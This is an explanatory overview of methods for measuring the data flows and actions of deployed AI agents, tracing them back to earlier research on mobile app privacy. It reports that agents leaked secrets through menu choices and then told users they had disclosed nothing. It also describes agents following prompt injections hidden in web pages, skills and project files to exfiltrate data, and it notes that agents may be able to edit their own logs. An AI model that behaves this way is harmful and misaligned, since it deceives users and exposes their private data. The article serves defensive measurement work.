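# Measuring what deployed AI agents send and do in real use

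## What counts as an agent sending or doing something in real use?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a series of steps for a user. Unlike a chatbot that only replies with text, an agent can open web pages, fill in forms, run commands, edit files and send messages, often with the user's accounts and permissions. Companies sell agents as browser extensions, chat products with their own cloud browser, command-line programs and parts of business software.

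Users do not see much of this activity. Staufer, Feng and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that ten provide a detailed trace of their actions. The 15 people in the preliminary study for *PrivWeb* (2025), a privacy add-on for web agents, frequently misunderstood what agents did with their data. To learn what agents send and do, researchers therefore have to record it themselves, as others did earlier with mobile apps, and they must first decide what to count.

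### Model, harness and tool call

Definitions of "agent" vary with their purpose. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) wanted to find agents that employees run without permission on office computers, so they count any software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. A script of a few dozen lines can qualify. Staufer and colleagues wanted to document important products, so they also require that a system can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. The looser definition is better for studying data flows, since a small script can send out as much personal data as a commercial product can.

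The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and keeps its memory. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its coding product Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Usage of the term varies. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some authors separate a "scaffold", the instructions and tool definitions assembled beforehand, from the harness that executes them, although in practice the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold as it runs. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) proposes four necessary conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of what enters and leaves the model's working text; and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. The term "evaluation harness" refers to a different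 kind of program, which sets a model standard tasks and scores the results.

*Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop a browser agent runs. The software sends the model a description of the current page, receives an instruction such as "click this link", executes it, and then either stops or repeats these steps. Each request by the model to do something outside itself is a tool call. Many tools come from other companies, and 20 of the 30 products in the index support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a separate program offer an agent access to a calendar, a database or a messaging service.

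A language model has no network connection of its own. It produces text, and the harness acts on that text. A complete log of tool calls therefore covers every action the model specified, but it may miss what the harness sends on its own or what a web page sends once the harness has opened it.

### What one clinic booking sends

Suppose a woman asks an agent in her browser to book an appointment at a skin clinic next week, at a time when she is free, and add it to her calendar. The browser runs on her laptop, and the model runs on a company's servers. Her request sets off many flows, where a flow is one transmission of data from a sender to a recipient.

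Her instruction goes to the model provider, and so does a description or picture of each page the agent visits. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, its browser agent takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and whatever is visible there becomes part of the conversation. If the clinic's patient portal shows an old diagnosis beside the booking button, the provider receives the diagnosis. An automated safety check may also examine the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check. On the same page, Anthropic strongly advises against using the product to process medical or health information. Switching products would seldom keep page contents from reaching a provider, since seven of the eight browser agents that Ukani and colleagues examined work only with models on remote servers.

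To find a free hour, the agent sends a request to the calendar service through a connected tool. The service returns her appointments for the week, and the harness includes them in the text it sends to the model on the next turn of the loop, so a request to the calendar company also discloses her appointments to the company that runs the model.

The clinic's website receives the name, date of birth, telephone number and reason for the visit that the agent types into the form, which is the flow she asked for.

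The website may then cause data flows that neither she nor the agent requested. Many sites contain trackers, code that reports visitors' activity to advertising or analytics companies, typically from the moment a page loads, as Rutgers' *Invisible Codes on Hospital Websites Put Patient Data at Risk* explains. The news organisation The Markup tested the sites of 100 leading American hospitals for *Facebook Is Receiving Sensitive Medical Information from Hospital Websites* (2022). On 33 of them, clicking the button to schedule an appointment sent data to Facebook, along with the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The Markup's *This Children's Hospital Network Was Giving Kids' Information to Facebook* (2022) found that the data sent from one children's hospital network's site included the doctor, the specialty and in some cases the child's full name. After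 the first of these reports, 28 hospitals removed the tracker or blocked it from sending patient information, according to The Markup's *Meta Faces Mounting Questions from Congress on Health Data Privacy* (2022), so the figure of 33 is out of date, but the practice continues. Bloomberg Government's *State Health Sites Send Private Data to Big Tech* (2026) reported advertising trackers on almost all of the 20 state-run health insurance exchanges in the United States, some of which were sending more than state officials realised.

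An agent that clicks the scheduling button can set off such a tracker just as a person can. Researchers who find the resulting data flow must decide whether to attribute it to the agent. The agent caused it by visiting, but the clinic's web developers put the code there, and the flow might have occurred without any agent. Ukani and colleagues handle this by counting only the privacy risks that a user would not have faced in the ordinary browser the agent is built on.

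Finally, the maker of the harness collects data about how its product runs. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes this for Claude Code. By default, for customers who use Anthropic's own service, the program sends Anthropic measurements of speed, reliability and usage patterns, and sends error reports to Sentry, an outside company. Before its page-fetching tool opens an address, the program also sends the site's name to Anthropic to check against a blocklist. It doesn't send the rest of the address or the page's contents, but the name alone can reveal something sensitive if the site belongs to, say, a specialist clinic. Users can turn off each of these transmissions, and some are off by default when the customer reaches the model through another company's cloud, so the same product can send different data for different users.

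The first party is the company whose product the user chose, and a third party is any other company that receives data through it. The patient chose the clinic, so on the clinic's website the clinic is the first party and the tracker's owner is a third party. She also chose the agent, so its maker is a first party too. Most of the 30 indexed products rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If an agent's maker doesn't own the model, the model provider is a third party that receives nearly everything. Whether a flow is a leak depends on what the user wanted and what the situation allows, not on these labels.

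### What the agent does

The same booking involves several acts. The agent clicks through the clinic's pages, dismisses or accepts a cookie banner, picks a doctor and a time, and submits the form. It adds an entry to the calendar. It may also save the confirmation to her disk or send a message, such as an email to the clinic about a referral. Some harnesses also write files about the session itself. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the program stores each message, tool use and result in a plain text file on the user's machine. Changes to local files are often reversible, and Claude Code takes a snapshot before each edit so that it can be undone. Snapshots can't undo actions on remote systems, so the clinic would have to cancel the appointment.

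Acts and flows overlap. A click on a website is also a message to whoever runs it, and the choice of what to click can disclose a fact without the agent typing it. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tests this. In one scenario, the user has told the agent not to reveal personal details. The agent reads on one site that the user belongs to a trade union, then registers the user for an event on another site, which offers registration through the union or without any organisation. Agents that had read of the membership registered through the union in 90.3% of sessions, and the second site's access log recorded the choice. In the clinic example, an agent that has seen a diagnosis might pick "follow-up for an existing condition" from a menu where "general appointment" would have done. A researcher who searched only the typed text would miss this disclosure.

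### Benchmarks, scripted runs and field records

Evidence about agents comes from three kinds of study, and much confusion in the subject comes from quoting one as if it were another.

A benchmark places a model in an imitation environment with prepared tasks. *AgentTell*, for example, has 100 tasks on artificial web pages and covers 9,760 sessions with six models. Across all its scenarios, agents that held a secret revealed it through their actions in 61.1% of sessions. The design gives unusually clean comparisons because every option on the second page completes the task equally well, so the agent is never forced to make the revealing choice. However, the 61.1% rate is specific to those pages, since a real clinic's form may offer no neutral option, or no option related to the secret. Deployed products also add permission prompts, blocked sites and action screening, any of which could change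 the outcome.

In a scripted run, researchers operate a deployed product themselves, usually with an invented user. Ukani and colleagues did this with eight browser agents and a persona called Sarah, who lives in Madison, Wisconsin. They asked the agents to find the cheapest price on a set of shoe pages, some of which requested her personal details. The products were real, with their own harnesses and safeguards, but the shop was the researchers' own. Such a run can show that a product is capable of sending a user's postcode to a shop that doesn't need it, but not how often this happens to customers, who bring years of email, settings they only partly remember and their own errands. Scripted results also go out of date quickly. Director, one of the eight products, ran a browser 16 major versions out of date when the researchers tested it in September 2025, and had a current one by mid-November.

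A field record is a record of a session in which a real user gave the agent a real task. Only field records can show what people delegate and how often a given flow or act occurs in those tasks. They are a poor basis for explaining why it occurs, because the researcher did not choose the task, cannot restore the website to its state during the session, and may not know which facts on the screen the user considered private. For example, if no diagnosis is disclosed in a thousand sessions, it might be because the agent avoids disclosing diagnoses or because very few users had one on the screen.

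Even the trackers on a page can differ with the visitor. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) compared automated visits with visits by human participants. It found that agents recorded more third-party tracking and more of the trackers the participants had encountered, but also activity absent from the human visits. So The Markup's hospital figures can't be applied directly to patients who send an agent.

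### Vantage point, ground truth and coverage

Because of encryption, what an observer can learn about an agent's behaviour depends on the vantage point, the place from which they observe it. Nearly all web traffic travels under TLS, a protocol in which the two ends of a connection agree on a key that nobody in between holds. An observer on the office network can see that the patient's laptop is exchanging data with a model provider, when, and how much, but cannot read the prompt. Canale and Soulis add that such an observer cannot tell which program opened the connection, and sees no outside traffic at all if the model runs on the laptop. Timing and volume still carry information. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) used an automated browser to put 150 prompts to each of a set of popular agents and captured the traffic to study what its patterns reveal. Someone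 who controls the laptop can record the form there, because the browser must hold it unencrypted before sending it. They cannot do this when the agent's browser runs in the cloud, as with ChatGPT Agent, because the form then travels from the provider's machine to the clinic without passing through the laptop. The clinic can still read what reaches its server, and the provider can read what reaches the model, but each sees only part of what the agent sends and does.

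Researchers check a detector against ground truth, which is independent knowledge of what really happened. Canale and Soulis obtained it by building the programs they set out to detect: 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads. The harmless programs included "behavioural twins", which act exactly like an agent but connect to a non-AI service. Two simple detection rules flagged every twin as an agent, an error that would have gone unnoticed on a computer whose contents nobody knew. For disclosures, researchers can plant a seeded value, a unique invented fact that they will recognise if it turns up elsewhere. Agents that withhold real details often enter made-up ones, and a common postcode could be either, so Ukani and colleagues gave their persona an uncommon location. Researchers can't use the agent's own account as ground truth, because in 34.5% of the leaking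 sessions in *AgentTell*, the agent assured the user in its final response that it had disclosed nothing.

Coverage is the share of a system's possible or actual behaviour that a study could have recorded. A study that records the patient's browser only until the confirmation page appears will miss an email that the agent sends two days later. Even regular inspection of a machine can leave large gaps in time. In a test by Canale and Soulis, about one scan in three detected an agent that worked intermittently. Possible behaviour is even harder to cover, because people can ask an agent for anything they can put into words, and there is no list of all requests to sample from.

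### How an agent differs from an ordinary app

An ordinary app's developers write its routines in advance, so the same button usually runs the same code, whereas an agent's actions depend on the task and on what it encounters along the way. According to Anthropic, the model in Claude Code decides each step from what it learned in the previous one, over dozens of actions if necessary. Identical requests can also end differently. In the trade union scenario, roughly one session in ten did not follow the majority, even though the agent had the same secret and the same instruction to keep it. One run of the clinic booking therefore shows only one possible outcome, and an agent that keeps the diagnosis secret in that run may disclose it in the next. Researchers have to repeat sessions and report rates. They also need comparison sessions in which the agent never learned the secret, since an agent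 might choose the revealing option for an unrelated reason, such as where that option appears on the page.

An agent can also reword what it passes on. An app usually transmits an email address verbatim or in a fixed encoding, so a researcher who knows the address can search for it. But an agent that has read "moderate plaque psoriasis" in the patient portal may write "long-standing skin problem" on the clinic's form. Rewording also happens inside the harness. When a long session fills the model's working text, Claude Code replaces the earlier part with a summary. A subagent, which does part of a job for the main agent, returns a summary of its work instead of the full record. A fact may therefore be paraphrased two or three times before it leaves the laptop, and a search for the original words would miss it.

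## How did researchers find out what mobile apps send?

Smartphones raised the same problem about fifteen years before agents did. Android, Google's phone operating system, asked users whether an app could read their location but gave them no way to learn whether the app then sent it to a map service, an advertiser or nobody. Few companies publish their apps' source code, so researchers had to observe the apps as they ran. Within a decade, they went from studying 30 apps operated by hand to more than 88,000 operated by software. Their methods are the closest model for studying agents.

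### Following a label through the phone

In *TaintDroid*, Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) modified Android to track private data from the moment an app obtained it, using a technique called taint tracking. When an app requests the phone's position, the modified system labels the coordinates it returns as "location". Whenever the app computes something from them, the system copies the label to the result. If labelled data reaches the network, the system logs the label, the app and the destination.

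The system copied labels according to a few rules. If t(x) is the set of labels on a variable x, the instruction a = b sets t(a) to t(b). After a = b + c, t(a) is the union of t(b) and t(c), so a value computed from a location and a phone number carries both labels. After a = 5, t(a) is empty, because a constant written into the program contains nothing private. To save time, the system kept only one set of labels for each array, each message between apps and each file, so harmless data could get a label from the data stored with it. A computation-heavy test ran only 14% slower with tracking, whereas tracking every machine instruction had slowed earlier systems by a factor of 2 to 20.

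Enck and colleagues tried this on 30 apps, drawn at random from 358 popular ones that could use the internet and also the location, camera or microphone. They operated the apps by hand for a little over 100 minutes, during which the phone opened 1,130 connections. The system flagged 105 of these as carrying private data. Of those, 37 were clearly legitimate because they came from Google's map software, which needs a location to fetch a map. The other 68 came from 20 apps. Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising servers without asking, in some cases when the app was not showing an advertisement. Four of the 15 sent it in a binary format, so a search for the coordinates as text would have missed it, but the system could still detect it by its label.

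An app can evade the labels through an implicit flow, in which private data determines what the program does without the program copying it. For example, the app can test whether the first digit of the phone number is 5 and, if so, write a 5 of its own into a message. By repeating the test for each digit from 0 to 9 in every position, it can write out the whole number. The system logs nothing, because the digits in the message are constants and constants carry no label. TaintDroid did not track implicit flows, because doing so requires analyzing the program's structure, slows the phone and produces false alarms. It also lost track of any data that left the phone and came back in a server's reply.

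An honest app has little reason to contain code like that, but in a language model the distinction between copying and influence no longer holds. The model computes each word of its output from all the text in its input, so tracking a label through the arithmetic would put it on every word. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a cautious rule that gives the model's answer the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions it received. This ensures that no data loses its label, but it may be far too strict. In the clinic booking, even the clinic's street address in the calendar entry would count as medical data once the portal page with the old diagnosis was in the model's input. One remedy is to work out which messages influenced an answer, then generate the answer again from those alone, so that it needs fewer labels.

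Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argues that taint tracking designed for program memory does not work for agents, because information also spreads when an agent rewords it, lets it influence a decision or keeps it in memory for a later session. Wen's alternative, NeuroTaint, searches the record of a finished session for evidence of each of these routes. In 400 test scenarios, it detected far more of the connections between untrusted inputs and sensitive actions than an earlier system for controlling information flow in agents. However, NeuroTaint's evidence is weaker than that of Enck and colleagues, who could usually confirm a flag by finding the coordinates in the packet, because no comparable check can confirm that a diagnosis influenced an agent's choice from a menu.

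### Searching the traffic

Studies like TaintDroid were limited to tens of users because few people will replace their phone's operating system for a study. Other groups recorded network traffic instead, since data has to cross the network to reach a company's servers.

Ren, Rao and colleagues (2015), in *ReCon*, routed all of a phone's traffic through their own server. They used the virtual private network (VPN) feature built into phones, so the method worked on iPhones, Android phones and Windows phones. In the laboratory, they typed unique names and passwords into 100 popular apps on each system and searched the traffic for them. They couldn't search volunteers' traffic this way because they didn't know the volunteers' personal details. Instead, they used the laboratory traffic to train classifiers, which learned which words in a transmission accompany a leak of private data. For one advertising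 company, the word "idfa" was enough to identify a leak. Companies format their messages differently, and more than 95% of the classifiers trained for a single destination and operating system were more accurate than one general classifier.

Ninety-two volunteers used the system for at least a week. It flagged 9,573 of about 1.12 million transmissions. The volunteers confirmed 5,351 of these, rejected 39 and left 4,183 unjudged. Most of the unjudged ones contained device identifiers, which people can't easily look up. So the flags were reliable where users could check them. Volunteers judged only what the system had flagged, so the figures give little indication of how many leaks it missed. The researchers also left encrypted traffic unread to protect the volunteers' privacy. They still found 21 apps that sent usernames or passwords without encryption, including the dating app Match.com and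 a reference app used by more than a million health professionals. Nearly all traffic is now encrypted, so the same method would reveal little about an agent.

A second group moved the recording onto the phone itself. *Haystack* (Razaghpanah, Vallina-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2015) describes an app, later renamed Lumen, that anyone could install from Google's store. Android treated the app as a VPN and sent it all the phone's traffic, but the app inspected the traffic on the phone and forwarded it directly to its destination. Because Haystack ran on the phone, it could look up which app had opened each connection. If the user agreed a second time, Haystack also performed TLS interception. It installed a certificate that made the phone trust it, then decrypted, examined and re-encrypted each message. Some apps accept only certificates their developers have chosen, a precaution known as certificate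 pinning. Haystack let such traffic pass unread, but could still record that the app had rejected its certificate.

*Tracking the Trackers* (2016) explains that Haystack searched for personal details that it read from the phone itself, so the researchers never had to learn them. It sent only summaries off the device, such as the domains an app had contacted. For that reason, the university's ethics board did not class the project as research on human subjects. Haystack had 450 users in 2015, and by the time of *The Era of TLS 1.3* (2019) the Lumen data covered more than 92,000 Android apps. The researchers excluded web browsers to keep users anonymous.

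The ethics board's reasoning and Lumen's exclusion of browsers don't suit a study of agents, because a record of an agent's tasks is also a record of the person who set them, and many agents work inside browsers.

Reading volunteers' encrypted traffic soon became much harder. Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021) report in *A Fait Accompli?* that Google blocked tools that depend on a user-installed certificate when it introduced Android 7 in 2016, because of the security risks, and that it does not allow these tools in its store. Researchers could still get around the block on phones they owned.

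### Thousands of apps on the researchers' own phones

Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, used both kinds of recording on the same phone. They altered Android to log each time an app read protected data, and they ran a modified version of Lumen to see what the app then sent. Instead of a person, a test program called the Monkey, which comes with Android's developer tools, operated each app by tapping and swiping at random for ten minutes. Eight phones could test about 1,000 apps a day.

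Of the 5,855 free children's apps the researchers tested, 73% sent sensitive data over the internet. Most of this data was identifiers. 3,454 apps sent advertisers the phone's advertising ID, while 107 sent the owner's email address and ten sent the phone number. The 73% is a minimum because the Monkey tapped at random and missed screens and connections that a human tester reached.

The researchers owned the phones, so they could list every identifier in advance and search for each one in several forms. One form was a hash, a scrambled version of a value that is always the same for the same input. A company that receives a hashed serial number can still use it to recognise the phone, and a researcher who knows the serial number can compute the same hash and look for it. To avoid counting stray numbers as locations, the researchers required latitude and longitude to appear in the same packet,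 accurate to about 100 metres. Some advertising companies disguised data with their own encodings, such as a mask made from the word "encryptionkey", and the researchers worked these out by hand.

Testing with random taps, though crude, also helped researchers check whether apps followed the law on children's data. American law requires a parent's verifiable consent before an app collects most personal data from a child under 13. Random taps cannot provide that consent, so an app that sent personal data during the test would also send it for a child whose parent had not consented. Among the apps that sent personal data, 87% had at least one version that sent it before the first tap.

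### Tracing a transmission to its cause

In *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019) extended this platform to find out whether apps obtain data that Android's permission system denies them. They collected 252,864 versions of 88,113 popular apps and ran each version for ten minutes on one of about a dozen phones. Their findings about Unity, a software package used to build many mobile games, show how the procedure works.

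Before each run, the researchers noted the phone's identifiers and location. The identifiers included the MAC address, a number assigned to the phone's network hardware. Android lets an app read this address only if the app has a certain permission. While the Monkey tapped, the researchers recorded requests to Android for protected data, the files and low-level system functions that the app used, and network traffic with the encryption removed.

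The researchers then decoded the data. Apps often transmit data in base64, a standard way of writing binary data as text, and some advertising code applied it twice, reversed the result or shuffled its alphabet. Whenever the researchers worked out a new encoding, they added a decoder for it and analysed the entire dataset again.

Next they searched the decoded traffic for the phone's known values and excluded every transmission from an app that had permission to read the value it sent. The remaining transmissions contained data that the apps should not have been able to get. For example, several games sent hashes of the MAC address to Unity's servers without having permission to read the address.

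Examining every suspicious app by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers grouped the transmissions by type of data and destination. Transmissions in the same group turned out to have the same cause, usually an SDK, which is a package of another company's code that developers build into their apps. The researchers therefore reverse engineered one example from each group, which means they worked out from the finished program how it operates. In Unity's case, they traced the hash back to a system function that returned the MAC address without checking for permission.

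Finally, the researchers picked a fingerprint, a piece of text specific to the code responsible, and searched every app for it. For Unity, they used the error message that appears if the call to that function fails. They had observed 42 apps sending the MAC address to Unity without permission, and they found the error message in 12,408 apps.

Using the same procedure, the researchers found that SDKs from two Chinese companies, Baidu and Salmonads, shared the IMEI, a number unique to each phone, through hidden files on the memory card. An app with permission to access the IMEI wrote it to a file, where apps without that permission read it. When the researchers replaced the contents of the files with their own values, the SDKs sent those values to the companies. This is stronger evidence than a match between two strings, because it shows that the values sent came from the files.

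### Lower and upper bounds

Researchers found the 42 apps through dynamic analysis, which means running a program to see what it does. They found the 12,408 by reading the programs' code to see what it could do, a method called static analysis.

Between 42 and 748 apps use Unity's method to take the MAC address without permission in real use. The lower bound is the number of apps observed doing so. The true count may be higher because the Monkey may not have reached the right screen in other apps, or their traffic may have used pinning or an unknown encoding. The upper bound comes from the code search, since an app can't use the method without containing the code. Of the 12,408 apps that contained it, only 748 lacked permission to read the address, so the rest weren't circumventing anything. Counting all 12,408 as offending apps would overstate the number at least sixteenfold.

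Both bounds can be wrong. The upper bound can miss apps because, according to a finding cited by Reardon and colleagues, around 30% of apps produce or load some of their code only while running, so a search of the installed files can't find it. An app could also contain a version of the code without the error message. The lower bound fails if researchers misinterpret an observed event, as they nearly did with location data. Seventy apps sent a location without having permission to read one. Matching values alone would have led the researchers to accuse dozens of these apps wrongly, because most had received the location from advertising servers, which had probably estimated it from the phone's internet address. When the researchers repeated the test in another place, the estimates were less precise. They found one app that did circumvent the permission, the photo app Shutterfly, which read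 the coordinates stored in the user's pictures.

Results also depend on the tool. Ren and colleagues applied four tools to 750 apps, and at least one tool flagged 278 of them for leaking data. ReCon flagged 155, the static analyser FlowDroid 91, a system built on TaintDroid 90, and a tool that combines static and dynamic analysis 64. Some of the apps FlowDroid flagged may never run the leaking code, so the 278 may not all leak data. Of the 81 apps flagged for leaking location, ReCon flagged 29 and FlowDroid 52, so a study that uses only one tool can give misleading results about which data apps send.

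For agents, the lower bound still holds, but the upper bound mostly disappears. Where a harness's code is available, researchers can read it and find the routines that report errors or usage to the maker, just as in an app. But no particular line of code makes the model disclose a diagnosis, so researchers can't search for one. The list of tools an agent can call limits what it can send, but only loosely, since an agent with a browser can type anything it has read into almost any website.

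### What an agent study can reuse

The app studies worked best when the researchers knew the private data in advance, and a scripted run with an invented user gives the same advantage. No list of decoders covers an agent's paraphrases, so it helps to seed values that the agent is likely to copy exactly, such as a reference number or an unusual surname. For facts that the agent will probably reword, researchers can adapt the test with the hidden files. They can run the same booking many times with one diagnosis and many times with another, then check whether the agent fills in the clinic's form differently. This doesn't require matching strings, and it can also detect a disclosure that the agent makes by choosing from a menu.

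Recording at several levels helps establish which component sent the data. On the phones, one log showed that an app had read a value, and another showed that the value had left the phone. With an agent, a researcher can compare the tool calls with the network traffic. If data reaches an advertising company and no tool call contains it, the likely source is the harness or the code of a web page the agent opened. Agents have no good counterpart to Android's permissions, which gave Reardon and colleagues a machine-readable list of what data each app was allowed to access. An agent's permission to use a calendar does not specify which appointments it may mention, or to whom.

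If fixed code produced the traffic, grouping it by destination should save as much work as it did with apps. A thousand error reports from one harness to one company probably have a single cause, so examining one closely may explain the rest. If the model wrote the text, researchers have to read a sample from each group, because two messages to the same clinic may mention a diagnosis for unrelated reasons. One agent may have been filling in a form that asked for it, while the other volunteered it.

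Researchers who discover a new encoding can repeat their analysis only if they still have the original traffic. Reardon and colleagues could keep theirs because it came from test phones and contained nobody's secrets. Lumen's developers had promised their users to collect only summaries, so they could apply a new decoder only to future traffic. Researchers who study agents can keep complete records of scripted runs and search them again when, for example, they discover that a harness sends page text inside compressed images. But they can't go back and check field data that they chose not to store to protect users' privacy.

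## Which instruments can record an agent's traffic and actions?

On phones, researchers combined an operating system log with a record of network traffic. On a laptop running an agent, they can record at more points, from the harness to the network outside the machine. Instruments close to the model give the best evidence of why the agent did something, but they don't record what happens outside the software they are part of.

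### The harness's own log

Most harnesses already keep a log. Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, records each session as a series of steps, each with the model's reasoning, the action it chose and the result. Collecting these logs takes almost no effort. They also preserve the order of the user's request, the model's decision and the tool call, which researchers using any other instrument have to reconstruct afterwards.

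A log of tool calls doesn't show what a program does once the harness has started it. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran Codex in a virtual machine and also recorded its activity from the operating system. In one task, Codex wrote a short program to look up seven titles from a bibliography that contained invented references. The harness's log contains one action, but the operating-system record shows 35 connections to Crossref, a registry of academic publications. The same gap can hide an attack. In an example the researchers constructed, a script uploads the user's private SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and then performs the check the user expected, but the log shows only one command that finished successfully.

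Some model providers return the model's reasoning in encrypted form, so the log contains the agent's actions but no readable reasoning. An agent also usually runs with its user's permissions, so it may be able to edit its own log. Researchers who suspect an unwanted action need a record that the agent can't change.

### Recording inside the browser

For an agent that works on websites, researchers can record requests in the browser, where their contents are still readable. They can write an extension or use the debugging interface that web developers use to inspect pages. It shows each request a page makes, including its destination, its contents and usually the code that started it. In the clinic booking, this would show the form going to the clinic and a tracker's script reporting the click to an advertising company. Because the record includes the script, the researcher can tell that the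 clinic's page sent the report and the agent did not type it.

The browser can also record the page as it was when the agent made a choice, which helps in judging disclosures made by clicking. If an agent selected a diagnosis from a menu, for example, researchers can check whether the menu also offered "general appointment" before concluding that the agent revealed the diagnosis unnecessarily.

A recorder attached to the clinic's tab misses requests from the background process of the agent's extension, including those that send screenshots to the model provider, unless the researcher attaches a recorder to that process too. The tab recorder also misses commands and file changes outside the browser. If the user and the agent share a browser, the record may not show which of them clicked, because clicks the agent sends through the debugging interface can register on the page as a person's.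 The harness's log can show which clicks the agent sent.

Researchers must update the recorder as browsers change, and some agents come with their own browser, which may not support it. Websites can also detect some recorders and treat the visitor as a bot, which changes the behaviour under study.

### TLS interception and certificate pinning

The interception that Haystack performed on phones also works on a laptop, where a proxy can record traffic from every program, including the harness. Normally, when a program connects to the clinic's website, the server presents a certificate signed by an authority the device trusts, which confirms that an encryption key belongs to that site. A researcher can intercept the connection by adding their own authority to the device's trusted list and routing the traffic through a proxy. The proxy connects to the real clinic, creates a certificate in the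 clinic's name, signs it with the researcher's authority and presents it to the program. If the program accepts the certificate, the proxy has one encrypted connection to the program and another to the clinic, and can read the traffic that passes between them.

An agent's connection to the model provider is especially informative if the harness runs on the laptop, because the model's replies contain the tool calls and the harness's next request contains their results. A researcher can reconstruct much of the session from these without the harness's log, and can also read the usage measurements and error reports that the harness sends automatically.

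Pinning prevents a proxy from reading a program's encrypted traffic, and it led some phone apps to reject Haystack's certificate. A program that pins checks the certificate or key it receives against a built-in copy. The proxy's certificate has the right name and a signature the device trusts, but the wrong key. The proxy can't use the genuine key because only the real server holds its secret half. The program therefore closes the connection, and the researcher learns only which server it tried to reach. Researchers can alter the program on their own machine to skip the check, but they may have to do so again after each update. Other programs don't pin but keep their own list of trusted authorities, so the researcher has to add the proxy's certificate there separately.

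Interception also puts volunteers at risk, because anyone who obtains the secret key of the researcher's certificate authority could impersonate any website to the volunteer's device, including their bank's. Even complete interception provides no information about the files an agent deleted.

### Joining prompts to acts in the kernel

The kernel is the core of the operating system. A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or make a network connection. A recorder in the kernel therefore captures these actions whether the agent performed them directly or through a script.

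*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that records an agent's traffic and actions using eBPF, which lets an administrator attach small, safety-checked programs to the kernel and other software while they run. The tool uses two sets of hooks and needs no changes to the agent.

One set of hooks is attached to the encryption library, the shared code that many programs use for TLS. A program sends a message by passing readable text to the function SSL_write, which encrypts it, and receives one by calling SSL_read, which returns readable text. The hooks copy the text at these two points, capturing the prompts and the model's replies. Pinning doesn't prevent this, because the program still connects to the genuine server and receives its certificate. But the hooks have to fit the encryption code that the program uses, so a harness with a different library needs different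 hooks.

The other set records system calls that start programs, open files and make connections. Since a computer makes these calls constantly, AgentSight keeps only those from the agent's process and its descendants. If the agent starts a shell and the shell starts a download tool, AgentSight records the calls from both.

AgentSight then joins the two records using three clues:

- **Descent:** the process that acted is a descendant of the agent's process.
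- **Timing:** the act came shortly after a reply from the model, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching text:** a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

A second language model reads the joined record and looks for signs of trouble. In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to build a software project whose instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent obeyed the prompt and sent the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which traced the sequence from the web page to the upload, and the second model identified it as an attack. Recording slowed three programming tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%. The evidence consists of case studies, and Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the system connects an act to the wrong prompt. Errors seem likely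 when an agent works on several things at once, because two replies may arrive close together and mention the same file.

All three clues fail when an agent's action is delayed. Suppose an agent writes a script and schedules it to run every hour. The operating system's scheduler, which is not a descendant of the agent, starts the script long after the model's reply, and AgentSight doesn't record the scheduler's processes.

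*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces actions to the prompts they came from, using labels that persist in the kernel. When the hook on the encryption library detects a new prompt, the system gives it a number and attaches that number to the process that sent it. Any process started by a numbered process inherits the number, as does any file it writes. The file then passes the number to any program that later opens or runs it. Network connections carry numbers in the same way. TaintDroid's labels on phones instead recorded what kind of private data a value came from.

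Bao and colleagues tested the labels on a scheduled script that opened a connection through which an outsider could control the computer. AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the exchange in which the model wrote the script. In another test, one session planted a malicious command in a guidance file that agents read when they start work on a project. A later session read the file and ran the command, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

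Labels that spread this easily could soon end up on everything. To limit this, AgentLoupe gives each new prompt a fresh number, even if the session has already read a labelled file, and separately records the link between the old and new numbers. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels still spread too far or get lost. AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same tasks.

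Both systems suit coding agents, which work mainly through files and commands. They are less informative about a browser agent, because choosing an item from a web menu might not use a file, start a program or open a new connection. If the browser sends the choice to the clinic, a hook on the browser's encryption code could capture the request, but not the other options on the menu. Both systems also require administrator rights and copy very private text, so they are easier to justify on a researcher's machine than on a volunteer's.

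### Rules for unwanted acts

A kernel record of even a short session is too long to read in full. AgentSpy searches it with fixed rules, each of which tests a single system call. The rules fall into four classes:

- reading passwords, keys and other secrets;
- changing or deleting files outside the folder where the agent is supposed to work;
- running programs from untrusted locations, or gaining extra privileges;
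- contacting servers that are not on a list approved for the task.

In the SSH key example, the script breaks one rule when it opens a private key and another when it connects to the unlisted server. The alerts identify the file and the server but do not contain the data sent. Together they are strong evidence of a leak, though less direct than finding the key in the traffic.

Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on five attacks hidden in "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent. They ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those 18 attacks. AgentSpy raised no alert in the other 32 runs. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, and ordinary users give agents a far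 wider range of tasks than the five tested.

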